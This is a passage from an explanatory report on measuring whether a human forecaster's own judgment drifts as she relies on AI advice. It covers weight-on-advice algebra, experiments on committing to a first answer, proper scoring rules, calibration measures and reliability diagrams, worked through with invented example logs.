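| Fixed rule | 0.230 | 0.231 | 0.229 |
| Weight on advice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average squared gap between Agnes (unaided) and AI | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Agnes's aided score improves every year, so a manager who saw only her final probabilities would be pleased. Meanwhile, her unaided score has worsened from 0.160 to 0.190. The fixed rule does about as well as it always did, so the questions probably haven't become harder. The AI has improved a great deal, and she relies on it much more.

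The rows are connected by some simple algebra. If she moves the same fraction of the way to the AI's number every time, then

aided score = (1 − w) × unaided score + w × AI's score − w(1 − w) × gap

where the gap is the last row of the table. The first two terms are an average of the two scores, weighted by how much she relies on each. The last term is a bonus for disagreement, since errors that differ partly cancel when she averages them. For Year 3 the formula gives 0.3 × 0.190 + 0.7 × 0.120 − 0.21 × 0.06, which is 0.128.

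With a weight of 0.7 on the AI, only 30% of any change in Agnes's unaided score reaches her aided score if the gap stays the same. Her decline of 0.03 therefore worsens her aided score by only 0.009, which the AI's improvement more than offsets. The more she relies on the AI, the harder it is to detect a decline in her own judgment from her aided score. By the same formula, the scores in Great Falls and Seattle had little room to change, because the forecasters put a weight of only about 0.2 on the guidance.

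In Year 1, Agnes and the AI together did better than either did alone. By Year 3, she would have scored 0.120 by copying the AI, so her adjustments were making its forecasts slightly worse. On these figures, she was right to rely on it more and should have gone further, even though her ability to work without it was declining.

The weight she gives the AI's advice will vary from case to case, so her actual aided score won't match the formula exactly. If her score is clearly better than the formula predicts, she is probably following the AI in the right cases.

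When only one thing changes, the pattern is fairly easy to recognise:

| What changed | Unaided score | AI's score | Aided score | Weight on advice | Fixed rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes judges worse | Worse | Same | Worse, but by less | Same | Same |
| The AI improves | Same | Better | Better | Same at first | Same |
| Agnes relies more on the AI | Same | Same | Closer to the AI's | Higher | Same |
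| The questions get harder | Worse | Worse | Worse | Same | Worse |

Real logs will mix these patterns, and some questions get harder for Agnes but not for the AI. If her firm starts building hospitals, she may face permits she has never dealt with but the AI has read a lot about. Her unaided score would then get worse even though her judgment of familiar jobs was as good as ever. She can check for this by comparing her unaided scores on the same kinds of job across years.

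Changes in the AI should be easier to date, because they happen when a new version arrives. Running both versions on new cases for a few weeks is a fairer way to measure the improvement than running the new version on last year's cases, because those files may now contain letters that give away the outcome.

A person's aided score can also depend on how well the AI's numbers complement their own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile they had partly seen. Participants gave a probability, saw the AI's and then gave another. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied which cards people saw. In one group, this often made people less confident in red when red was more likely than the AI's number implied. People in that group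 who started with the wrong guess were at least 15 percentage points less likely to end with the right one. So Agnes's aided score could fall if her information changed, even if the AI stayed as well calibrated as before.

The three numbers show that Agnes's unaided judgment got worse, but not why. She might have stopped practising because of the AI, or she might have lost a colleague who used to warn her about slow suppliers. To narrow down the cause, she would need other evidence, such as the record of a similar scheduler who works without AI.

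### What the first number costs

Writing down a first number may change how Agnes uses the advice, because people can be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start, while the other eight had to record their own diagnoses first and could then revise them.

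Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. Even where they had disagreed with the AI, they revised about 5%. They reported 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. This made them less accurate when the AI was right and more accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% and 91%. The AI alone scored 94%. We can't tell from the experiment whether the eight stuck too closely to their first answers or the eleven relied too heavily on the AI, and both may be true.

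A second experiment with visual puzzles by Cohen and colleagues also suggests that people may gain less from an AI if they answer before seeing its answer. People who had the AI's answer from the start scored 29 to 36 points higher than a separate group without AI, although that AI was right only 60% of the time. In the first experiment, where people answered first, the gain was only 13 points. The puzzles were different, so this is a loose comparison. Answering first also doesn't always make people stubborn. Everyone in the city manager game answered first, and by the fitted measure they still moved more than halfway to the city AI's advice.

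The radiologists who committed first averaged 189 seconds per image, compared with 191 for those who didn't. But the experiment had only 19 participants, who worked at very different speeds, so it could easily have missed a moderate delay. If Agnes needs an extra half minute per entry, that will add a little over three hours a year for 400 entries. The greater burden is that she has to study the file before she sees the AI's answer. She might otherwise have skimmed it, though skimming may be how her judgment got worse.

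The log also lets a manager see how often Agnes follows the AI, which may affect how she uses the AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) treats workers' concern about their image as an obstacle to using AI at work. Its experiment compared workers whose reliance on AI was visible to an HR evaluator with workers whose reliance was not. Agnes's firm could reduce this pressure by giving her control of the individual entries.

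### Withholding the AI's advice at random

If the first number never affects anything, Agnes may stop taking it seriously. Her unaided score would then fall because she was trying less hard, but the decline would look like a loss of skill. Liu and Sinchaisri dealt with this by basing a quarter of each round's score on the first forecast. At work, the natural solution is to have her rely on her own judgment some of the time.

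One way to do this is to withhold the AI on a random fifth of cases and show its advice from the start on the rest. This saves time and avoids anchoring on a first number, but it leaves only 80 unaided judgments a year. If Agnes is calibrated and always says 80% or 20%, the standard error of her yearly Brier score (the typical size of its chance error) is about 0.027 with 80 judgments and 0.012 with 400, while her whole decline over three years was 0.03. She also couldn't calculate her weight on advice, because no case would have both an unaided and an aided judgment.

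A combination seems better, in which Agnes enters a first number for every case and the software then shows her the AI's advice in four cases out of five, chosen at random. In the rest she gets no advice and has to act on her own number. Since she doesn't know in advance which cases these are, she has reason to take every first number seriously, and all 400 remain usable. If she wants to know whether committing first makes her ignore good advice, she can have the software show the AI's number first in another small random group and compare the aided scores.

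The software has to choose which cases Agnes decides without the AI. When participants in the city manager game had to type a code to see one AI's advice, 20 of the 69 never got it in ten rounds and three got it every time. If Agnes chose when to skip the AI, she would probably skip it on easy cases, and her unaided score would look too good.

Withholding the AI's advice makes the forecasts behind some decisions worse, and the loss grows as the AI improves. In Year 3, Agnes would base 80 decisions on forecasts that score 0.190 instead of the 0.128 she could have had with advice. That may be acceptable for brick deliveries. Where a mistake could injure someone, she should see the AI's advice on every case after logging her own first forecast, and accept weaker evidence about how she performs alone.

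### When AI has already shaped the briefing

So far, "unaided" has meant that Agnes hasn't yet seen the AI's probability. But she may have read an AI summary of the permit file, or a supplier's report that another AI wrote. If so, her first number already reflects some AI advice, and her measured weight on advice will be too low.

Suppose a forecaster would have said 50% after reading the original documents, but she reads an AI summary instead and logs 65% as her unaided judgment. The AI then forecasts 80%, and she revises her forecast to 71%. Her recorded weight on advice is (71 − 65)/(80 − 65) = 0.4. Measured from the 50% she would have given without the summary, it is (71 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.7. If AI writes more of her briefing each year, her unaided score may improve while her recorded weight falls, making her look more independent even as she relies more on the AI.

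Asking her how much the summary influenced her won't solve this. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes changed their judgments more.

Each entry should therefore list any AI-written material that Agnes read before giving her first number. On a few randomly chosen cases each quarter, she could also work from the original documents alone. This is slow, but her firm needs these cases if it wants to know how she would cope without any AI. If it is only deciding whether to keep paying for the AI's forecasts, it should compare her judgments before and after she sees them, with the usual briefing in both cases.

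Even those cases record the judgment of someone who has worked with AI for years, and no later entry can show how she judged before that. If the firm hasn't introduced the system yet, Agnes should start her log now.

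## Which scoring rule should the record use?

The Brier score is the best main score for a log like Agnes's, as long as it is reported with her calibration error and discrimination. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which suits people whose decisions depend on whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%. Both are proper scoring rules, unlike some simpler scores that would reward Agnes for becoming overconfident.

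### Why honest judgments score best

When Brier proposed his score in 1950, he complained that existing schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than what the weather would do. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the general definition of a scoring rule that avoids this. A rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

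The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose Agnes believes an event has probability q but states p. She expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her statement has no effect on the last term, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is again better. Many sources leave out the minus sign, which makes higher better. Agnes's expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected score is again lowest at p = q.

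The absolute difference between probability and outcome has an expected value of q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so the best expected score is at one end of the scale. Whenever Agnes thinks an event is more likely than not, she gets her best expected score by saying 100%. The table shows her expected scores for an event she believes is 80% likely.

| She states | Absolute difference | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
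|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Infinite |

If Agnes's judgments drifted from 80% and 20% to 90% and 10% while events kept happening at the old rates, her average absolute difference would fall from 0.32 to 0.26, so her score would improve because of the drift she is trying to detect.

Gneiting and Raftery found a similar failure in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and its typical error was about 1.5 times the spread of the runs, so a well-calibrated forecast had to be wider than that spread. Under four proper scores, the forecasts that scored best were 1.6 to 2.4 times as wide as the spread. Under a linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the best width was one twentieth of the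 spread.

In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score. They first described it as strictly proper and corrected this in March 2026 after readers objected. For a single question, the square root turns the Brier score back into the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is already very close to reporting one's true beliefs. Agnes can therefore convert her yearly average Brier score into an index if her manager finds it easier to read, but she shouldn't convert each judgment before averaging.

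### What a confident mistake costs

| She states | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for a miss at 99% is only a fifth larger than for a miss at 90%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is twice as large at 99% as at 90%, and three times as large at 99.9%. Agnes's 100 judgments from the quarter, with ten misses at 90%, have a Brier score of 0.17 and a logarithmic score of 0.54. If she had given one of those ten events 99% instead, her Brier score would be about 1% worse and her logarithmic score about 4% worse.

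Both averages are noisy over 100 judgments. If Agnes is calibrated and always says 80% or 20%, the typical chance error is 0.024 on an expected Brier score of 0.16, and 0.055 on an expected logarithmic score of 0.50. The logarithmic average is therefore no noisier than the Brier average relative to its expected value, as long as she avoids extreme probabilities. But a single miss at 99.9% adds 0.069 to her logarithmic average, more than its typical chance error for the whole quarter. The same miss adds 0.010 to her Brier average, less than half its typical error.

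This sensitivity can also help the logarithmic score reveal some kinds of drift sooner than the Brier score. If her judgments drift from 80% and 20% to 90% and 10%, her expected Brier score rises by 0.01 and her expected logarithmic score by 0.044. When she compares 100 judgments from before the drift with 100 from after it, the Brier rise is about a quarter of that comparison's typical chance error, and the logarithmic rise is about two fifths of its own, so neither would be visible in so few judgments.

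One forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong makes the average logarithmic score infinite, however good the other forecasts are. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, a study of online forecasters, used the Brier score and noted that a logarithmic score would need some adjustment for forecasts of 0 and 1, which were "not uncommon" in its data. The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-no questions, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Any such limit is partly arbitrary. If Agnes's software changed 100% to 99%, a miss would score 4.6, and if it changed 100% to 99.9%, the same miss would score 6.9.

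MacKay (2025) argues in *Who has the best probabilities?* that an infinite penalty is sometimes accurate, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt. But when Agnes types 100% for a brick delivery, she probably means that she has stopped worrying about it, and she isn't staking the firm on it.

### Which errors should matter most?

If Agnes overstates a probability by four percentage points, she adds 0.0016 to her Brier penalty on average, whatever the true chance is. Her average logarithmic penalty rises by about 0.003 if she says 54% when the true chance is 50%, but by 0.041 if she says 99% when it is 95%. The logarithmic score also penalises overconfidence more than an equal amount of caution, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves. If the true chance is 90%, saying 95% adds almost twice as much to the average logarithmic penalty as saying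 85%, while the Brier score penalises both errors equally.

*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the score is flawed, using a simple case in which it seems to rank two forecasts in the wrong order. Such cases are easy to construct. If a delay has a 5% chance, someone who calls it impossible can expect a better Brier score than someone who says 12%. Many people would prefer the second forecaster, who at least warns them that a delay can happen, and the logarithmic score also gives that forecaster the better expected score.

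Whether the Brier score's answer is wrong depends on what the firm does with the forecast. If an unnecessary booking of a backup crane costs €1,000 and being caught without a crane costs €9,000, Agnes should book one once the chance of a delay passes a threshold of 10%. Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's theorem that a proper score for yes-no questions is a weighted mixture of losses from decisions like this one, each with its own threshold. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The logarithmic score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a decision with a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as one with a 50% threshold.

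The purpose of the forecasts seems the best basis for choosing between the logarithmic and Brier scores. Metaculus chose the logarithmic score partly because it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) also recommends choosing by purpose, and suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. Most of Agnes's decisions have thresholds well away from 0% and 100%, so the Brier score fits her work. It would be a poor guide for someone who judges whether scaffolding will collapse, because those probabilities are very small and need separate treatment.

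Another argument for the logarithmic score is that only the probability given to the actual outcome should count. MacKay gives the example of an imaginary football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster gave Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing. Another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster gave the actual result a higher probability but gets a slightly worse Brier score, because the first spread the remaining probability more evenly. MacKay finds this unfair. When there are more than two outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only proper score that is unaffected by how a forecaster divided the remaining probability.

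The dispute doesn't arise on yes-no questions, because p fixes the probability of the other outcome, but it does when Agnes forecasts a date. If a permit arrives on Wednesday, a forecast with most of its probability on Tuesday was more useful than one with most of it on a day next month, but the logarithmic score gives no credit for being close. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that do. Metaculus surveyed its users on the question, found them fairly evenly split, and kept the logarithmic approach.

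The logarithmic score has one clear mathematical advantage in that it gives linked events the same total penalty whether one scores them separately or together. Suppose Agnes gives a permit an 80% chance of arriving on time, and the crane a 90% chance if the permit does. Both happen. Her logarithmic penalties of 0.22 and 0.11 add up to 0.33, the same as the penalty for a single forecast of 72% that both would happen. Her Brier penalties for the separate forecasts add up to 0.05, but the penalty for the joint forecast is 0.08.

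### Why calibration error can't stand alone

Calibration error is not enough on its own, even though drift is a change in calibration. It isn't a proper score, and Agnes could lower it by making less informative forecasts.

Suppose she is perfectly calibrated and gives 80% to fifty events and 20% to another fifty. The number that happen in each group will usually differ by chance from the expected 40 and 10, so her measured calibration error will average about 0.003. If she said 50% for every event, the error would average half as much, because chance has less effect on the results of one group of 100 than on those of two groups of 50. She would look better calibrated, but her expected Brier score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.25. If she instead made finer distinctions and stayed perfectly calibrated, with ten forecasts at each of ten levels from 5% to 95%, her measured error would average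 about 0.017. That is more than the 0.01 caused by overly extreme forecasts in her earlier log.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that the problem is general. With the existing measures they examined, replacing every forecast in a log with the forecaster's average forecast never increases the calibration error, whatever the outcomes, and often reduces it.

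People can also repair a poor calibration record by adjusting later forecasts, a problem that *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) discusses. If only 30 of Agnes's 40 events at 80% have happened by November, she can enter ten near-certain deliveries at 80%. Once they arrive, 40 of the 50 events will have happened, which is exactly 80%. The Brier score discourages this, because stating 80% for something she considers 99% likely adds 0.036 to her expected penalty.

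Hartline and colleagues designed a calibration measure whose expected value can't be lowered by false reports. It cuts the probability scale in two, adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes on each side, and squares both sums. It then averages the result over every possible cut and divides by the square of the number of judgments. The measure removes the reward for vagueness but does not replace a measure of discrimination. In the example with fifty events at each level, honest judgments of 80% and 20% would have the same expected value as a flat 50%.

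### Scores for costs and dates

Agnes also estimates quantities, such as how many working days a permit will take. She might give a range that she thinks has an 80% chance of containing the answer. Counting how often her ranges contain the answer isn't enough, because she could reach 80% by giving an absurdly wide range four times out of five and an impossible one the fifth time.

The interval score prevents this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

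interval score = width + (2/α) × distance outside the range

Here α is the probability she leaves outside the range, which is 0.2, so each day outside the range adds 10 points. If she says 20 to 40 days and the permit takes 30, she scores 20. If it takes 43, she scores 20 + 30 = 50. A more cautious range of 15 to 50 days would score 35 in both cases. Lower scores are better, and the scoring rule is proper.

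Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods of producing 95% ranges on 100,000 simulated forecasts. The ranges from all three methods contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest average range still had a worse interval score than the standard method, 10.6 against 9.6, because its ranges became narrow when the outcome was most uncertain.

If Agnes can give probabilities for the whole range of dates, she can use the continuous ranked probability score. It applies the Brier score to the question "will it have happened by this time?" at every possible moment and adds up the penalties. Suppose she gives a permit a 20% chance of arriving by Monday, 60% by Tuesday, 90% by Wednesday and 100% by Thursday, and it arrives on Wednesday. Counting in whole days, her penalties are 0.04, 0.36, 0.01 and 0, for a total of 0.41 days. A colleague who said only "Tuesday" scores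 1 day, the distance from the right answer. The score therefore allows a fair comparison between someone who gives probabilities and a person or AI that gives only a date.

Scores for quantities are in days or euros, so Agnes should keep them separate from her Brier scores. Large projects will also dominate an average in euros. She can reduce this effect by dividing each cost score by the project's original budget. The score remains proper because the budget is fixed before she makes her forecast.

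### Adjusting for difficulty

A Brier score of 0.17 may be excellent for unpredictable permits and poor for routine deliveries. Skill adjusts for this by measuring the percentage improvement over a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

In the invented three-year log, Agnes's unaided score rose from 0.160 to 0.190 while the fixed rule's score stayed near 0.23, so her skill fell from 30% to 17%.

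Subtracting the baseline's score from Agnes's keeps the score proper, because her forecasts can't change the baseline. Dividing by the baseline's score is riskier, since that score depends on the outcome. Suppose the baseline gives an event 10% and Agnes believes 20%. The baseline's penalty will be 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so dividing makes her errors count 81 times as much when it doesn't. If the software calculated her skill on each judgment and averaged the results, she would get her best expected score by stating 0.3%.

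The problem largely disappears if Agnes calculates skill once, from the two averages over the whole log. Murphy found that this version encourages only modest misreporting and is close to strictly proper for collections of 100 forecasts or more, so her 400 judgments a year are enough. Dividing by a constant, such as the 0.25 that someone would score by always saying 50%, is safe with any number of forecasts.

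Skill still doesn't make all logs comparable. A forecast of the average rain frequency scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. An improvement of 0.01 is therefore 4% skill at the first location and 11% at the second. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from sets of events with different frequencies.

Another approach is to compare forecasters who answered the same question. Metaculus's Peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, so hard questions affect all participants alike. It stays proper on a given question if the other forecasts don't depend on that forecaster's. But *Scoring Rules*, a guide on the Alignment Forum, warns that comparison with a crowd encourages people to answer only where they think they know more than the crowd. To avoid this, Agnes would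 need to answer every question on a list that someone else had drawn up.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) also divides each difference by the spread of Brier scores on that question. This suits the paper's purpose of ranking past forecasts, but as an incentive it has the same problem as ratios, because the spread also depends on the outcome.

Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes much of the luck. MacKay shows that if two people's probabilities typically differ by 0.1, the chance error in the difference between their Brier scores is at most 0.01 over 100 questions. The chance error in Agnes's own score was 0.024. But a relative score doesn't show who has changed. If her colleagues start using a better AI, she will fall behind them even if her judgment is as good as ever. The fixed rule forecasts less well than her colleagues do, but it is a steadier baseline for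 detecting drift.

Comparing people who answered different questions takes more assumptions. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a method from educational testing to estimate each person's expertise and each event's difficulty together. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, also adjusts for difficulty, because its expert human forecasters answered their questions in 2024 and newer AI systems answer different ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls the adjustment a serious attempt but points out that the comparison is still extrapolated. These methods need many forecasters with overlapping questions, which a firm with one scheduler doesn't have.

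### What to report each year

To track drift, Agnes should report the Brier scores of her unaided and aided judgments, along with the calibration error and discrimination of each. She should also report the fixed rule's Brier score on the same questions, to check how difficult they were. The Brier score also suits her three-number record, because the formula that relates her aided score to her own judgment and the AI's works only for squared errors.

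She should choose this main score before looking at the results, so that she can't later pick whichever score makes her look best. She can still calculate other scores, such as a logarithmic score, at any time, because the log keeps the original probabilities.

Calibration error and discrimination need to be shown separately every year, because changes in them can cancel out in the Brier score. If Agnes's calibration error fell from 0.01 to zero while her discrimination fell from 0.09 to 0.08, her Brier score would stay at 0.17, as long as the share of events that happened stayed the same.

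## How is a reliability diagram read when there are only a few hundred judgments?

A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against the probabilities a person stated. Unlike the calibration error, it shows whether the stated probabilities at each point were too high or too low. With a few hundred judgments, it can reveal a large error across the whole scale, but most of its points are too noisy to interpret alone.

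Agnes draws a reliability diagram for the first year of her three-year log by sorting her 400 unaided judgments by stated probability. She uses only multiples of 10%, which gives nine groups. For each group, she plots the share of judgments whose event happened on the vertical axis against the stated probability on the horizontal axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration.

| She states | Judgments | Happened | Observed frequency | Range for a calibrated person |
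|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 4 | 7% | 3–17% |
| 20% | 60 | 14 | 23% | 12–28% |
| 30% | 40 | 10 | 25% | 18–43% |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20–60% |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 30–70% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 40–80% |
| 70% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 58–83% |
| 80% | 80 | 61 | 76% | 73–88% |
| 90% | 60 | 55 | 92% | 83–97% |

These invented figures give the Brier score of 0.160 that she had in Year 1. The last column will be explained shortly.

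She should also show the number of judgments in each group, for instance as bars along the bottom. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives an example in which very heavy rain followed 80% of the forecasts that gave it a 90% chance. The guide advises very little confidence in the 80% figure because the system had made so few such forecasts.

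### What the shapes mean

| Error | Points at low probabilities | Points at high probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Over-extremity | Above the diagonal | Below the diagonal |
| Excess caution | Below the diagonal | Above the diagonal |
| Probabilities too high throughout | Below the diagonal | Below the diagonal |
| Probabilities too low throughout | Above the diagonal | Above the diagonal |

Forecasts that are too extreme make the row of points flatter than the diagonal, and forecasts that are too cautious make it steeper. A general bias moves the whole row down or up.

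Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, gives an example of a general bias. Two experienced forecasters predicted icing on aircraft, and when they gave it a 50% chance in the next 1 to 8 hours, it occurred only about 25% of the time. Their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead lay close to the diagonal. Yet the short-term forecasts had more skill, improving on a constant forecast by 24% compared with 17% for the outlooks, because they better distinguished icing from no icing. This ability, called discrimination, appears in how far the points spread vertically rather than in their distance from the diagonal, and the points with many judgments count most.

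### How far chance can move a point

Suppose Agnes draws her diagram after one quarter, when she has made 20 judgments at 80%. If she is perfectly calibrated, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points. If only 14 of the 20 events happened, that would be weak evidence that she is overconfident, because a calibrated person would see 14 or fewer about one time in five. By the end of the year she has 80 judgments at 80%, and the standard error has halved to 4.5 points.

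*Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2007) introduced consistency bars, which show this scatter on the diagram itself. To compute them, software draws random outcomes for the whole log as if every stated probability were exactly right, works out the observed frequency in each group, and repeats the process thousands of times. A 90% bar covers the middle 90% of the simulated frequencies for a group. For 20 judgments at 80%, it runs from 65% to 95%.

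The last column of Agnes's table gives these bars, and all nine of her points lie inside them. One point outside would not have meant much either, because with these counts a perfectly calibrated person has almost a 40% chance of at least one such point in a year.

A point can fall inside its bar even when she is miscalibrated. If events she put at 80% happened 70% of the time, the observed frequency in a group of 20 would still fall between 65% and 95% about three times in four.

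The bars are also valid only if the outcomes are independent. A strike at the permit office could delay a dozen of Agnes's jobs at once. If the outcomes of any two judgments have a correlation of only 0.02, her 80 judgments at 80% carry as much information as about 31 independent ones, and the standard error grows from 4.5 to 7 points.

### Who chooses the groups?

*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Dividing the probability scale into 9, 10 or 11 equal intervals produced very different diagrams from the same forecasts.

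Agnes's round numbers give her natural groups. If she used values like 37%, or if her software merged neighbouring groups, different probabilities would be grouped together and errors in opposite directions could cancel out. In Year 1, events she put at 40% happened 50% of the time, and events she put at 50% happened 40% of the time. Plotted separately, both points are 10 percentage points off the diagonal. If she merges the groups, her average stated probability is 45% and 18 of the 40 events happened, which is also 45%, so the merged point lies exactly on the diagonal.

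Dimitriadis and colleagues remove this choice with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The method starts with a separate group for every distinct probability. Whenever a group has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, the method merges the two and calculates their joint frequency, until no such pair remains. In Agnes's first year it merges only the 40% and 50% groups. Anyone who applies it to the same log gets the same groups.

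Merged groups appear as flat stretches, which indicate that a person's distinctions carried little information. In the Niamey data, the European centre's system gave many forecasts between 40% and 81%. The method assigned all of them a frequency of 48%, so there was no sign that rain was more likely after an 80% forecast than after a 40% one.

In simulations with between 128 and 8,192 forecasts, isotonic regression estimated the true frequencies more accurately than the fixed groupings the researchers tried, except when the true frequencies hardly varied. The method's main assumption is that events become no less likely as the stated probability rises. This is usually sensible, but it would hide a real reversal, for example if Agnes said 50% whenever she hadn't read the file.

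She also shouldn't judge a correction on the data that produced it. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) notes that the fitted curve is always perfectly calibrated on its own data. If she uses the Year 1 curve to adjust her probabilities, she needs later judgments to check whether the adjustment works.

*Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression*, on R-universe, describes free software that draws these diagrams with either consistency or confidence bands. Consistency bands surround the diagonal and show what a calibrated person might produce. Confidence bands surround the fitted curve and show where Agnes's true frequencies probably lie, so they are more useful for judging how large an error might be.

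### Why the calibration error comes out too high

Even a calibrated person will show some calibration error by chance, and more of it when the log has more groups, as in the earlier example of finer distinctions. If the person gives a probability of p to each of the n judgments in a group, the expected squared gap between p and the fraction that come true is p(1 − p)/n. The group counts for n/N of the total, where N is the number of judgments in the log, so it adds p(1 − p)/N on average, regardless of its size.

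With Agnes's nine groups, the expected error is 0.0041. Her measured calibration error in Year 1 was only 0.0022, so she has no evidence of miscalibration. With steps of five points instead of ten, she would have 19 groups, and the expected error would double to 0.0083.

The same problem affects tests of AI systems. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and measured its calibration error with 15 groups. The usual estimate, which averages absolute gaps instead of squared ones, was consistently large.

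*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) recommends a correction that meteorologists had proposed earlier. Agnes subtracts f(1 − f)/(n − 1) from the squared gap in each group, where f is the observed frequency, and then averages as before. Her Year 1 error becomes −0.002. A true calibration error can't be negative, so she should read this as no detectable error.

### A straight line in log-odds

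Four hundred judgments can't determine nine separate frequencies precisely, but they can estimate two numbers fairly well. The log-odds model supplies those two numbers, a slope and an intercept:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = intercept + slope × ln(p/(1 − p))

Here f is how often events happen when Agnes states p. As before, a slope below 1 indicates that her probabilities are too extreme, and a negative intercept indicates that they are too high. A slope above 1 or a positive intercept indicates the opposite error. The software finds the slope and intercept that make the 400 outcomes most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression with the log-odds of her stated probability as the only predictor, so she doesn't have to group her judgments.

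For Year 1, the slope is 1.02 (standard error 0.10) and the intercept is −0.03 (standard error 0.12), both consistent with perfect calibration.

Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, fitted the line to 868 ice hockey forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight. The slope was 1.40, which suggests the forecasts were too cautious, and the fitted correction widened their range from 26–78% to 18–84%. They also generated random forecasts over almost the same range. These had a slope of 0.07, and the correction narrowed their range to 51–56%. A low slope can therefore mean that a person's numbers have become more extreme, that the person knows less, or both.

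The slope is hard to estimate when stated probabilities vary little. In *External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021), Snell, Archer and colleagues simulated tests of a model that predicts blood clots. With 461 patients, the 95% interval for the slope was 0.46 wide on average, and they needed 2,430 patients to narrow it to 0.2. In other simulations, where predictions hardly varied, the interval was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events. Agnes's interval for Year 1 is 0.38 wide, and it would have been much wider if she had mostly said 40%, 50% or 60%.

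The line can also misdescribe an error that affects only part of the scale. Suppose events Agnes puts at 90% happen 80% of the time, while those she puts at 10% happen 10% of the time. The line has a slope of 0.82 and an intercept of −0.41, which looks like mild over-extremity plus a general bias. It also implies that events she puts at 50% happen 40% of the time, although she never used that number. So she should draw the line over the diagram and check whether the points follow it.

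Stated probabilities of 0% and 100% have no log-odds, so she would have to replace them with something like 1% and 99%. The line also doesn't measure discrimination. In Guthrie and Franck's simulations, forecasters who knew little but stayed near 50% often looked calibrated in small samples.

### Comparing two years

By Year 3, Agnes's unaided Brier score has risen to 0.190. Her diagram now looks like this:

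| She states | Year 1 observed | Year 3 judgments | Year 3 happened | Year 3 observed | Year 3 range for a calibrated person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 90 | 18 | 20% | 6–16% |
| 20% | 23% | 50 | 12 | 24% | 12–30% |
| 30% | 25% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 17–43% |
| 40% | 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 20–70% |
| 50% | 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 30–70% |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 30–80% |
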